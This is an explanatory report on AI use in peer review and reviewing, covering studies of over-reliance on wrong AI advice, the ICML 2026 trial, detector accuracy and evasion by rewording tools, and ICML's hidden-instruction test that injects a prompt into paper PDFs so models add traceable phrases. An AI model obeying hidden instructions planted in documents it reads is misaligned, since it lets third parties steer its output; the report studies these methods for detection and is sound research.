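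That figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because many people would have chosen the tempting wrong answer without help. Participants with no chatbot got 45.8% of the problems right. Those with one got 71.0% right when it was set to be accurate and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong, so wrong advice lowered accuracy by about 14 percentage points. Having the chatbot also raised average confidence from 65.3% to 77.0%, even though about half of its answers were wrong.

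Reviewers who have already formed a view may still be swayed by a model. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which students answered 30 questions alone and then discussed five of them with a model. In the first experiment, students learned the correct answer after each discussion, and in the fifth discussion the model always argued against the student's original answer. After the model had been wrong four times in a row, 61% of students switched to its answer, compared with 95% when it had been right all four times.

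These rates are high partly because the researchers told the model to be persuasive and chose for each student a final question they were unsure about. The effect of feedback is more relevant to reviewing. Across the experiments, participants learned to distrust a bad adviser only when they found out the correct answers. Without that feedback, a consistently wrong model persuaded them 48% of the time and a consistently right one 38%. The reviewer of the analyst's report would find out about the land sale only after the purchase, if at all.

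Expertise only partly protects reviewers from wrong AI advice. The review article *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The researchers had invented the suggestions, so the experiment shows how radiologists respond to advice they believe comes from an AI, not how often a real product would mislead them.

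Advice can also discourage people from admitting ignorance. In five experiments reported in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants with access to AI advice almost stopped saying "I don't know", although the advice was usually wrong. This matters in a review because "I could not assess the revenue figures" would have been a useful warning to the director.

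In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, participants received a small bonus for accuracy and immediate feedback. This raised the rate at which they rejected wrong advice from 20% to 42%, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, but they still accepted more than half of it.

### What reviewers say about their checking

In a survey by Kim and colleagues, 83.7% of the ICML reviewers who used LLMs described their checking as very or extremely careful, and 82.6% said they stood behind every substantive claim in their reviews. Nobody observed the checking itself. ICML reviewers know their field and may well check more carefully than people solving puzzles in a laboratory, but the survey can't show by how much.

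Of the reviewers who used a model, 57.2% said it had made them more confident in their evaluations. Shaw and Nave's results suggest that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy, since their participants also became more confident when half the advice was wrong.

Software reviewers also say they are cautious. In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), 61.1% of 239 practitioners said they required more evidence before approving AI-written code than human-written code. 43.9% said they would block an AI-written change if doubts remained, compared with 19.4% for a human-written one.

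Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment in which developers behaved differently from how the survey respondents described themselves. Singh and colleagues asked 385 developers whether to accept revisions to code, labelling each revision as the work of a person or an AI. The label had no clear effect on their decisions, but they accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. These were different developers making a smaller decision, so the experiment does not prove that the survey respondents were wrong about themselves, but it suggests that knowing a model wrote something may not be enough to make a reviewer more careful.

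### Judging before or after seeing the answer

One precaution is to have reviewers record their own view before they see the model's. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays. Those who recorded provisional findings first were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, whether it was right or wrong.

A larger trial found no overall advantage in having doctors answer before seeing the AI's opinion. In *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), 70 doctors worked through difficult diagnostic cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85% on average, and those who answered first scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. Doctors using only conventional resources scored 75%. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the group that saw the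 AI's opinion first scored 8.9 percentage points higher.

The AI alone scored at least as well as either group, so doctors who deferred to it usually scored better. The trial did not include deliberately wrong advice to test whether doctors would catch it. It also measured the quality of the final answer, not whether the doctor's judgement was independent of the model, which a two-party check requires. An organisation might reasonably accept a slightly lower average score in return for that independence.

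Everett and colleagues also saw signs that the doctors' answers influenced the AI. Doctors who answered first pasted their answers into the AI along with the case. The AI had instructions to analyse the case independently before considering those answers, but the transcripts suggested that it did not. A reviewer who pastes in his notes with the report may therefore get his own opinion back and mistake it for independent agreement.

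### When people and AI do better together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. In more than 95% of the human–AI systems studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

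When people were better than the AI at a task, the two together did better than either alone, but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If so, a reviewer who turns to a model because he doesn't understand the subject is also poorly equipped to judge when to overrule it.

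Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) found a similar pattern for generative AI across 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse by 0.35 than whichever was better, the person alone or the AI alone. The second figure is less certain because it rests on only 171 of the 1,955 results. AI agents searched for papers, screened them and extracted the data, and the researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage.

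### How much unaided reviewers miss

Reviewers working without a model do not set a high standard. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment at a large machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw inserted into a paper. GPT-4 could identify some flaws of this kind. Some reviewers may have noticed the flaw without mentioning it, but the result is still very poor.

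Medical journals have run similar tests with somewhat better results. In *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers and Asking Them to Sign Their Reports* (1998), Godlee, Gale and Martyn sent reviewers a paper with eight planted weaknesses, and the reviewers commented on an average of two. In *What Errors Do Peer Reviewers Detect, and Does Training Improve Their Ability to Detect Them?* (2008), Schroter, Black and colleagues planted nine major errors in each of three papers. Reviewers for the *BMJ* found an average of 2.58 in the first paper, and training made little difference.

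A reviewer who passes on a good model's comments may well report more real problems than one who reads the paper without a model, but the two may find different problems. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that human reviewers in the AAAI pilot said the AI reviews raised points that a person would have had difficulty catching and missed others that a person would probably have caught. This is the reviewers' opinion, not a count of errors, but it is a reason to want both a human and an AI review.

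### When a weak independent reader adds more

A weak reader who works independently can sometimes add more than a strong one who relies on the model. Suppose a report-writing model makes 100 mistakes across many reports, and a model reviewer finds 45 of them. The joint-failure formula gives this figure when each model fails on 10% of items and their errors have a correlation of 0.5. A person reading alone finds 29% of the mistakes, about the same share as the *BMJ* reviewers, and is equally likely to find a mistake whether or not the model reviewer does.

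| Review | Mistakes found | Mistakes left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A person passes on the model's comments | 45 | 55 |
| A person reads without a model | 29 | 71 |
| A model and a person review separately | 61 | 39 |

If the organisation can have only one review, it should choose the model's. The person's review would be better only if the correlation between the two models' errors were above about 0.68, which is higher than the 0.56 that Hossain and colleagues measured between leading models. The correlation might be that high when a model reviews its own report, but the evidence doesn't settle whether it is.

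Usually, though, the organisation can have both. The analyst can run the model's review herself in minutes, so a second person who only passes on its comments adds nothing new. Someone who checks the comments can remove false ones, but that still leaves the 55 mistakes the model missed, 16 of which the independent reader finds.

That number holds only if the mistakes the model misses are no harder for a person to find than the rest. They probably are harder, since people also tend to struggle with reasoning problems that most models get wrong. If the reader's success rate halves on those mistakes, he finds eight. If he can find only what the model finds, he adds nothing. His review is also useful only if he reads the report before the model's comments can steer him, and if his false objections take up no more time than his real ones are worth.

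Someone also has to take his objections seriously when the model has not raised them. If he asks about the land sale, and the analyst asks the model whether it matters and accepts a reassuring answer, his independent reading has achieved nothing.

The reader probably has the greatest advantage where he knows something the model was not given. Developers already report a shift in this direction, with 71% of those Newman and colleagues asked saying their reviews now focused more on higher-level concerns, such as a change's design and purpose. The reviewer of the analyst's report doesn't have to be better at accounting than the model to find the land sale. He might remember that the supplier sold a site last year and ask where the money appears in the accounts.

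## What changes in reviews and decisions

If delegation weakens peer review, the damage could appear in the scores, the decisions or the text of the reviews. The strongest evidence on scores and decisions comes from a randomised trial that Kim and colleagues ran at ICML 2026 with the conference's organisers, before their survey.

### The ICML trial

ICML had two policies, one that banned LLMs and a permissive one that allowed them for polishing and help with understanding. For 16,877 main-track papers, authors had agreed to either policy. Kim and colleagues moved a random tenth of these papers to the ban and left the rest under the permissive policy.

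| Outcome | Moved to the ban (1,686 papers) | Permissive policy (15,191 papers) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% |
| Mean score (1 to 6) | 3.31 | 3.32 |
| Mean reviewer confidence (1 to 5) | 3.57 | 3.55 |
| Mean review length, in characters | 3,383 | 3,633 |
| Area chairs' rating of the reviews (−2.5 to 2.5) | −0.05 | 0.03 |

Acceptance was half a percentage point higher under the ban. Given sampling error, the ban's true effect could be anywhere from a 1.7-point decrease to a 2.7-point increase.

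Reviews were about 7% longer under the permissive policy, and area chairs rated them slightly higher. Adjusting for length halved the difference in ratings. Length itself may have raised the ratings, since an earlier experiment at NeurIPS found that people gave higher ratings to reviews that researchers had padded without adding anything useful.

Papers under the permissive policy could also have reviewers working under the ban, which makes this comparison less clear. Kim and colleagues avoided this problem with a second randomisation, which compared reviews of the same paper. They took reviewers who would accept either policy and whose papers all allowed the permissive one, and randomly assigned 1,008 to the ban and 912 to the permissive policy. On the 940 papers with a review from each group, the average scores differed by 0.002 points (95% confidence interval −0.067 to 0.071). The permissive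 group's reviews were 5.5% longer, and area chairs rated the two groups' reviews about equally.

### Why the trial does not measure delegation

Both policies forbade delegation, so the trial compares a complete ban with permission for limited help.

Many reviewers also ignored their policy. Pangram's detector classed 48.2% of the reviews from reviewers randomly assigned to the ban as human-written, compared with 35.4% from the permissive group, so the assignment changed detected AI involvement in about 13 reviews in 100. Even if AI had raised the scores in those 13 by half a point each, the group's average would have risen by only about 0.06 points, which is within the trial's margin of error.

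The trial is good evidence that choosing between these two policies made little difference to average scores or acceptance rates, but much weaker evidence about what happens to a paper when its reviewer delegates the review to an AI.

Unchanged averages also don't show that reviewers judged papers equally well. Suppose careful reviewers give a strong paper 5 and a weak one 2, while careless reviewers give both 3.5. The average is 3.5 in both cases, and a conference with room for one paper accepts half of them. But the careless reviewers' scores don't help it choose the stronger paper. The ICML trial had no independent record of which papers deserved acceptance. It relied on area chairs' ratings of the reviews, and Kim and colleagues caution that LLM-generated reviews may look better without being more accurate or useful.

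### Whether AI-assisted reviews give higher scores

Studies without random assignment have found that AI-assisted reviews are somewhat more generous. In *The AI Review Lottery*, Russo Latona, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) used a text detector to identify AI-assisted reviews for ICLR 2024, then compared them with human reviews of the same papers. Scores in the AI-assisted reviews were 0.14 points higher on a ten-point scale. When an AI-assisted review and a human review had different scores, the AI-assisted score was higher 53.4% of the time.

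Russo Latona and colleagues also tested whether AI-assisted reviews affected decisions by pairing each paper that had exactly one such review with a similar paper that had only human reviews, matching all but one of the scores. Papers with the AI-assisted review were 3.1 percentage points more likely to be accepted, and those near the borderline were 4.9 points more likely.

Comparing reviews of the same paper rules out differences between papers, but not between reviewers. People who use a model may be less experienced or more lenient, and would have given higher scores anyway. The ICML trial avoids that problem through random assignment, but it doesn't refute the 0.14-point difference because it could not have detected an effect that small. On ICML's shorter scale, 0.14 points is roughly 0.08, and if that applied to 13 reviews in 100, the average would move by about 0.01.

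Emi found that ICLR 2026 reviews with more AI involvement had higher scores, which fits this pattern. Fully human-written reviews averaged about 4.1, according to Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025). This comparison is weaker than the one for 2024 because it does not compare reviews of the same paper.

Models reviewing alone give much higher scores than humans do. Baumann and colleagues had two models review 60 ICLR papers. The average score was 7.3 from GPT-5.1 and 6.1 from Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with 4.3 from human reviewers. The gaps in real reviews are much smaller, so most reviewers who use a model probably choose their own score or lower the model's. The size of the gap also depends on the model and the instructions.

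### Whether the scores still separate good papers from bad

*Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) found that LLM-assisted reviews were more lenient towards LLM-assisted papers than towards human-written ones. The study analysed more than 125,000 paper-review pairs from three conferences, estimating LLM use from wording. At ICLR in 2024 and 2025, LLM-assisted reviews gave human-written papers 0.25 points more than other reviews did, and gave LLM-assisted papers 0.63 points more. This difference matters because a conference can offset leniency by raising its threshold only if the leniency applies equally to every paper.

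Paper quality explained why LLM-assisted reviews seemed to favour LLM-assisted papers. These reviews were more lenient towards weak papers in general, and LLM-assisted papers were more common among the weak ones. Sharma and colleagues also had a model generate entire reviews, and the scores in these were so close together that they barely distinguished good papers from bad. This problem was much smaller when reviewers used an LLM but stayed involved.

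Baumann and colleagues tested how well review scores predicted ICLR's decisions for 2026. They took 8,015 papers with at least one human and one AI-generated review, and averaged the human and AI scores separately for each paper. In a randomly chosen pair of one accepted and one rejected paper, the accepted paper has the higher average human score about 82% of the time and the higher average AI score about 71% of the time.

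Part of that gap exists because many papers had more human reviews than AI ones, and averaging more scores removes more noise. Among papers with at least two of each, the figures were about 80% and 75%. The decisions are also an imperfect standard of quality. Area chairs made them after reading these same reviews, and ICLR had told them which ones two detectors had classified as entirely LLM-generated. If they gave those reviews less weight, even accurate AI scores would predict decisions badly.

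### Reviews that repeat each other

A conference could keep the same average scores while its reviewers increasingly list the same problems. The ICML trial did not measure overlap between critiques, but Gusev found that it rose from 8.4% in 2025 to 11.6% in 2026 among accepted ICML papers. Public records don't show which policy each reviewer was under, so he could not check whether the ban made a difference.

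Critique overlap between two reviews is the share of problems in the shorter list that also appear in the longer one. Suppose review A lists eight problems, B lists five and C lists six. A and B share one problem, A and C share two, and B and C share none. The overlaps are 1/5, 2/6 and 0, so the paper's average is about 18%. Together the reviews list 16 different problems, including four that only C lists.

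Short reviews can inflate the measure. If B had listed only two problems, including the one it shares with A, their overlap would be 50%, even though they still agree on only one problem. Gusev therefore repeated the main comparisons using pairs of reviews with the same list lengths, and overlap still rose.

The largest increase was at ICLR, between the 2026 and 2027 editions.

| ICLR reviews | 2026 | 2027 |
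| --- | --- | --- |
| Average critique overlap | 12.0% | 21.3% |
| Problems per review | 7.20 | 7.31 |
| Different problems in three reviews | 19.92 | 18.98 |
| New problems from a third review | 6.12 | 5.46 |
| Overlap of two unflagged reviews | 10.8% | 14.5% |
| Overlap of two flagged reviews | 14.1% | 27.5% |

In 2027, 75% of the criticisms in a third review were still new, down from 85%. That is a smaller loss than the near-doubling of overlap would suggest.

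Both sets of reviews date from the discussion phase, before reviewers had finished revising them, so the two years are comparable in that respect. But ICLR also changed its review form, which asked for weaknesses in 2026 and "critical weaknesses" in 2027. Reviewers who name only the most serious problems may well agree more often, whether or not they use a model, and Gusev's checks do not isolate the effect of this change.

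The form cannot explain the 4.5-point gap between flagged and unflagged pairs of reviews in 2026 and 2027, because the gap comes from comparing reviews of the same paper, and all of a paper's reviewers filled in the same form. The gap was already 3.0 points in the 2024 and 2025 editions. The 4.5-point figure probably reflects mostly 2026, since it includes only papers with at least four reviews and most papers in 2027 had about three. A regression that also included papers with three reviews put the gap at 7.7 points. Across five journal sources, mostly outside machine learning, the gap was 5.4 points.

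Gusev tested two explanations for the gap that don't involve shared judgement. One is that reviews in the same polished style are easier to match. He had a model rewrite two human reviews of each of 600 older ICLR papers without changing the reviews' content. Polishing raised overlap by 0.5 points and rewriting from an outline raised it by 0.9, so style accounts for only part of the gap.

The other explanation is that the detector flags reviewers who make common criticisms, whether or not they use a model. If so, the gap should also appear in reviews from before ChatGPT. Gusev treated the 45% of those reviews with the highest detector scores as flagged and repeated the comparison. The gap was −3.3 points for 2020, −1.2 for 2021 and 2022, and 0.2 for 2023, so a high detector score alone does not produce the gap.

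These controls strengthen the evidence linking the overlap to LLM use, but they do not prove that LLM use caused it. Reviewers who use a model might also be those who now spend the least time on a paper and notice only its obvious faults.

Overlap also rose between unflagged reviews. If it had risen only that much for every pair, the total increase would have been 3.7 points instead of 9.3. The remaining 5.6 points are associated with flagged reviews, but Gusev describes this split as accounting, not as an estimate of what LLMs caused. Gusev speculates that overlap between unflagged reviews may have risen because reviewers reworded criticisms from a model, which a text detector would miss. The new form is another possible reason.

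LLMs also measured the overlap. GPT-6 Luna's extraction of the criticisms agreed well with human labels, but there were no human labels for its matches, so Gusev compared them with the majority judgment of three other models. The majority confirmed about 84% of Luna's matches, and Luna found about 78% of the majority's. When each of the four models did both the extraction and the matching on a sample of papers, all four sets of results showed that overlap rose between 2026 and 2027 and was higher for flagged reviews. The amount of overlap differed between models, so the direction of the change is more reliable than the exact percentages, though all four models could share the same errors.

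### What reviews criticise

The subjects of reviewers' criticisms have also changed. Gusev found that complaints about clarity fell from 24% of criticisms at ICLR in 2020–2022 to 10% in 2027, and those about typos from 6% to 1%. Requests for broader experiments rose from 13% to 18%, and requests for better statistics from 2% to 7%. Reviewers' use of models could explain these changes, but so could authors' use, since papers polished with a model have fewer typos.

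Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of large language models on peer review opinions*, report that LLM-assisted reviews at ICLR focused less on originality and clarity than unassisted ones, while at NeurIPS the two differed little. The ICLR difference may come from a change in the review form. The unassisted ICLR reviews were from 2023 and the assisted ones from 2024 and 2025, and Gusev notes that the 2023 form had a separate field for clarity, quality, novelty and reproducibility, which later forms dropped. If reviewers are neglecting originality, that would be a serious loss, because conferences need experts in large part to judge whether ideas are new.

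A more distinctive sign of model use is criticism of the appendix, which ICML, for example, did not require reviewers to read. Ghosh, Saim and Jiang (2026), in *AI Reviews Are Biased Towards the Appendix*, asked four recent GPT and Claude models for conference-style reviews of papers with long appendices. On ICLR 2027 papers, 62% of the weaknesses the models listed drew at least partly on the appendix, compared with 8.4% in human reviews from the 2021–2024 editions.

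The reviews people submit have become more like the models' reviews. The share of criticisms that referred to the appendix was 6.1% for ICLR 2025, 11.3% for 2026 and 27.6% for 2027, when reviewers had access to the newest models. If unaided reviewers had kept their old habits and everyone else had copied criticisms from these models, a little over a third of the criticisms in 2027 would have come from a model. This estimate is only illustrative, because appendices may also have become longer or more important. Ghosh and colleagues call the rise a correlation in time, not proof that LLMs caused it. Each year's figure comes from 200 reviews, and a model classified each criticism by the part of the paper it referred to.

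The new form is an unlikely cause, since asking for critical weaknesses should steer reviewers away from supplementary details. The measure can also detect criticisms that reviewers took from a model and reworded, because rewording a complaint about the appendix doesn't change its subject.

Models also criticised the appendix differently from people. Presentation accounted for almost a third of people's complaints about the appendix and 2% of models' complaints. People's presentation complaints were often that the authors had moved something essential out of the main text. Models compared small details across sections and asked for repeated runs or significance tests. Human reviewers often challenged a paper's opening pages, where authors explain why the problem matters, but models almost never did.

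Ghosh and colleagues did not check whether the criticisms were correct, and a criticism of an appendix can identify a real error. In the analyst's report, the land sale might be visible only in a table on page 38, which a hurried person would skip and a model would read. The model would still have to flag that the sale undermines the case for buying the supplier, rather than list it as a minor mismatch between two tables.

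## Detecting that a model did the review

The rise in criticisms of appendices suggests that many reviewers use models, but it does not identify any of them. To learn more, an organisation can examine the text of each review, set a trap in the document under review, or keep records of how its reviewers work. The evidence it needs depends on what it wants to know. A conference that might punish a reviewer has to establish what that person did, while one that is planning next year's rules needs only the overall rate of model use among its reviewers. The director in the supplier example wants to find out whether anyone judged the report without relying on the model that wrote it.

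### What text detectors measure

A language model assigns a probability to every word that could come next in a text. The simplest detectors run a finished text through a model and average the log-probabilities of its n words:

score = (1/n) × Σ log P(word | the words before it)

Models tend to choose high-probability words, so a high probability score suggests that a model wrote the text. Two open-source detectors build on this. Fast-DetectGPT also compares each word with the alternatives a model could have chosen, and Binoculars compares the probabilities from two related models. The commercial detectors Pangram and GPTZero use neural networks trained on large collections of human and generated text.

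All these detectors analyse wording, so they can flag a reviewer who used a model to polish his own objections and miss one who reworded a model's objections by hand.

In *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026) measured how five detectors handle such cases. They started with 3,499 reviews that people wrote in 2017 or earlier, then had LLMs write or edit reviews of the same papers with different amounts of human input. Some models received only the paper and the reviewing guidelines. Others also received the main points of a human review, which they expanded to about four times the length. For the polished reviews, the model received only a human review, without the paper, and had to improve its language while keeping the content. The table shows the share of each kind of review that the detectors labelled as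 AI on the harder of two test sets, which included more models and more varied prompts.

| Detector | Generated from the paper | Expanded from a person's points | Polished | Unaided |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pangram | 97.0% | 92.6% | 3.1% | 0.0% |
| GPTZero | 96.0% | 89.4% | 3.4% | 1.0% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 72.1% | 63.1% | 4.6% | 0.2% |
| Average log-probability | 46.0% | 30.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
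| Binoculars | 21.6% | 14.1% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

The two commercial detectors caught nearly all the generated reviews and made few mistakes on reviews written without AI, although their training data may have included some of these old reviews. The errors on reviews polished with AI are more serious. NeurIPS 2025 had over 75,000 reviews. If every reviewer had polished their text within the rules, a 3% error rate would have meant about 2,250 false accusations.

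A reviewer's risk of being falsely flagged also grows with the number of reviews they polish with AI. Someone who polishes five has about a 15% chance that Pangram will label at least one as AI, if its errors are independent. The errors are probably correlated, because the same person and the same model produce all five reviews, and Pangram's error rate ranged from 0.5% for reviews polished by GPT-5 to 5.5% for those polished by a Qwen model. Pangram would then flag fewer innocent reviewers, but it would tend to flag each of them several times, which would look like stronger proof.

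Saha and colleagues also tested other kinds of help that a rule allowing polishing would probably permit. Pangram labelled at least 1% of reviews as AI after software translated them into another language and back into English. It labelled 2.4% as AI when the polishing prompt included style instructions, such as using short sentences.

Some "polished" reviews deserve to be flagged as AI. When models had the paper, a generous word limit and no explicit instruction to preserve the content, they often added new criticisms to the review they were polishing. Pangram labelled around 20% of reviews polished under these conditions as AI. The reviewers may have intended only to fix their language, but they would be submitting a model's criticisms as their own.

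Pangram estimated that 21% of ICLR 2026 reviews were fully AI-generated. Saha and colleagues argue that this figure may include many reviews with substantial human input, because Pangram labelled most expanded reviews as AI and only 5.8% as mixed.

Under a complete ban on LLMs, a "mixed" label also counts as evidence of a violation. Pangram still labelled 74.7% of polished reviews as human, so it would miss most polishing. GPTZero labelled only 10.5% as human.

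Given these results, light editing alone is unlikely to explain why Pangram classed 47.8% of ICML reviews under the ban as AI or mixed. If every ICML reviewer had polished with an LLM as carefully as in the experiment, Pangram would have classed only about a quarter of the reviews that way, although real reviewers may polish more heavily than the experiment allowed. When Saha and colleagues accepted every suggestion from the grammar checker Grammarly in 100 reviews, Pangram classed 89 as human and 11 as mixed.

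Tools that reword generated text to make it look human also make detectors less accurate. After one such tool reworded the generated reviews in an easier test set, Pangram labelled 44.6% of them as AI and 48.2% as mixed. GPTZero still labelled 86.7% as AI, but it also labelled as AI 65.6% of polished reviews that had gone through the tool.

### How many flags are wrong

A detector's false positive rate is the share of human-written reviews that it flags as generated. Anyone deciding whether to act on a flag needs a different figure, the share of flags that are wrong. That figure also depends on the base rate, which is how common generated reviews are.

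MELD, the detector used in Gusev's study of overlapping critiques, flagged all of 5,000 generated reviews, 39.5% of human reviews that a model had polished, and at most 0.4% of the pre-2023 reviews from each source. MELD is meant to detect edited text as well as generated text, so its flags on polished reviews are not necessarily errors, but they become false accusations if the rules allow polishing.

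Suppose a conference lets reviewers polish their reviews with a model and receives 1,000 reviews. Models generated 300 of them, reviewers wrote 400 and polished them with a model, and reviewers wrote the other 300 unaided. MELD would flag all 300 generated reviews, 158 polished ones and about one unaided one. Of the 459 flagged reviews, 34% would be by reviewers who had followed the rules. The table adds results for Pangram's "AI" label and for a second conference where only 20 reviews in 1,000 are generated.

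| Generated, polished and unaided reviews | Detector | Flags on generated reviews | Flags on polished reviews | Flags on unaided reviews | Share of flags on polishing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 300, 400, 300 | MELD | 300 | 158 | 1 | 34% |
| 300, 400, 300 | Pangram | 291 | 12 | 0 | 4% |
| 20, 400, 580 | MELD | 20 | 158 | 2 | 88% |
| 20, 400, 580 | Pangram | 19 | 12 | 0 | 39% |

Pangram's error rate on polished reviews is the same at both conferences, but its flags are much less reliable at the one where few reviewers delegate. By reducing delegation, a successful crackdown would also make each flag more likely to fall on an innocent reviewer.

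The same arithmetic can improve an estimate for a whole conference. MELD's 459 flags could also come from 457 generated reviews and no polished ones. In that case, Pangram would flag about 443 reviews, compared with 303 in the original example, so running both detectors would distinguish the two cases. This works only if the detectors' error rates on test reviews also hold for the models and prompts that reviewers use.

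A detector can have high reported accuracy and still misjudge polished reviews. *Are we still able to recognize pearls?* (Văduva, Oprea and Bâra, 2026) reports 99.61% accuracy for a system in which an LLM scores each review on eight markers, such as a lack of personal remarks. The data contained 5,772 human reviews from 2016 and 2017 and 2,000 generated ones, half of which came from prompts designed to evade detection. The data included no polished reviews, so the result does not show how often the system would accuse someone who had used a model only for wording.

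Training a detector specifically on peer reviews does not reliably solve this either, because conferences can't know in advance which models their reviewers will use. Saha and colleagues trained a detector that caught nearly every generated review and flagged only 1.4% of those a model had only polished, when its training data included reviews from the same models. When they left Qwen's reviews out of the training data, it flagged 11.5% of the reviews that Qwen had polished.

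### Comparing the criticisms themselves

A conference also has the paper, so it can generate its own AI reviews and check whether a reviewer raised the same points. This comes closer to testing for delegation, because the criticisms can stay the same even if the reviewer rewords them.

Saha and colleagues generated 45 reference reviews for each paper and measured how similar other reviews were to them. Average similarity rose with AI involvement, but the ranges overlapped too much to classify individual reviews reliably. A classifier flagged over 98% of reviews generated with a basic prompt, but also 4.0–8.2% of polished reviews and 2.0–4.0% of unaided ones, depending on how similarity was measured. Pangram flagged none of the unaided reviews. Even a careful reviewer who notices an obvious missing comparison will resemble a model that notices it too.

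*Sem-Detect* (2026) combines features of the wording with a comparison of individual claims. It relies on the finding that AI-generated reviews of the same paper share more claims with one another than human reviews do, even when an LLM has refined the human ones. The system misclassified fewer than 3.5% of LLM-refined human reviews as AI-generated, which is close to Pangram's 3.1%, though the two were tested on different sets of reviews.

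Comparing the reviewer's criticisms with the model's is more useful for judging what a review contributed. The company in the supplier example could ask the model for problems with the report ten times and check whether the reviewer's six comments all appear in the results. If they do, that is only weak evidence that he used the model, since any careful reader might object to an undefined abbreviation. But it does show that the company could have learned everything in his comments from the model. The company could then ask for another reading without accusing anyone.

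### How the hidden-instruction test works

ICML's test gives much stronger evidence against an individual. According to Agarwal and colleagues and Kim and colleagues, it had six steps:

1. The organisers created a dictionary of about 170,000 phrases.
2. They drew two phrases at random for each paper. The probability of drawing any particular pair was less than one in ten billion.
3. They added an instruction to the paper's PDF that a model would read but a person would not normally see. It told the model to include both phrases in its review.
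4. If a reviewer gave the PDF to a model and the model followed the instruction, its output contained the phrases.
5. Software searched the submitted reviews for the phrases.
6. A person examined every match to rule out innocent explanations, such as a reviewer who had noticed the instruction and mentioned it.

Rao, Kumar and colleagues (2025) introduce the method in *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews*. They argue that looking for words typical of LLMs is unfair to some reviewers. One reviewer might often use a word that most others rarely use, and the test would then flag that person every year. People's writing also changes as they read more text from models. A random draw avoids both problems because the organisers' choice of phrase doesn't depend on the reviewer's style.

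Suppose a human review happens to contain k of the phrases in a dictionary of size W. If the organisers draw one phrase at random, the probability that it is among those k is k/W. For a whole conference, these probabilities add up to an upper limit on the chance of even one false match:

P(at least one false match) ≤ (total of k over all reviews) / W

The standard statistical correction for testing many reviews at once would make the test useless. Rao and colleagues had a set of 109,989 invented citations, each a surname and a year. To keep the chance of any false accusation below 1% among 10,000 reviews, the correction would exclude any review containing more than 0.11 of these citations. A review that contained its assigned citation would have at least one, so it could never be flagged.

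Rao and colleagues instead count how often all the candidate phrases appear in all the reviews, without looking at which phrase belongs to which paper. With the same citations and the same 1% limit, the total can reach about 1,100. If it is higher, the procedure drops reviews or phrases from the test until the total is low enough. In their experiments, the method produced no false positives in more than ten thousand reviews.

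ICML's use of two phrases makes chance matches far less likely. A dictionary of 170,000 phrases contains about 14.4 billion possible pairs. If each of the roughly 53,000 reviews under the ban contained eight dictionary phrases by chance, each would contain 28 pairs, for a total of about 1.5 million. The probability of even one false match would then be at most about 1 in 10,000. That matches the organisers' figure, although the eight phrases are only an illustration.

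The guarantee addresses only the chance that a match is a coincidence, not what the reviewer asked the model to do. Agarwal and colleagues describe a match as showing only that the reviewer used an LLM at some point while composing the review, perhaps only to polish the text with the PDF attached.

### What the test misses

Under ICML's permissive policy, the test flagged 2.9% of reviews, while 91.5% of surveyed reviewers reported using an LLM. Most of the reported use was permitted, and much of it would not have put the phrases in a review, so the gap does not mean that the test missed nearly all the violations.

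A closer comparison is with the 16.2% who said they had used a model to draft an outline or parts of a review. The survey did not ask how many of their reviews this involved. If they did it for every paper, the test caught fewer than one in five of those reviews. If each did it for only one of about five papers, drafted reviews would make up about 3% of the total, and the test could have caught most of them. Some of the 2.9% of reviews that the test flagged were probably within the rules, since the permissive policy allowed polishing.

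Most of the reviewers caught under the ban had probably used a model for only some of their reviews, or edited its output in the others. Of the 506 reviewers with at least one flagged review, only 51 had flags on more than half of their reviews. Even at an 80% success rate, the low end for most models in ICML's trials, a reviewer who pasted unedited output into all five reviews would have had at least three flagged about 94% of the time.

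Rao and colleagues had higher success rates in 2025. With their best combination of phrase and hiding method, the models included an invented citation 98.6% of the time. The method also worked on up to 89% of AI-written reviews of grant proposals, so funding agencies could use it. These tests used models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the rates may not hold for current models.

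Because reviewers can avoid the test, a review without the phrases is very weak evidence that a person wrote it.

### The dispute over hidden prompts

NeurIPS also hid instructions in the papers it sent to reviewers for its 2026 meeting. Its reviewers may use chatbots for background research but may not upload papers to them, because the papers are confidential. The test suits this rule better than it suits ICML's permissive policy, because uploading a paper is itself a violation at NeurIPS.

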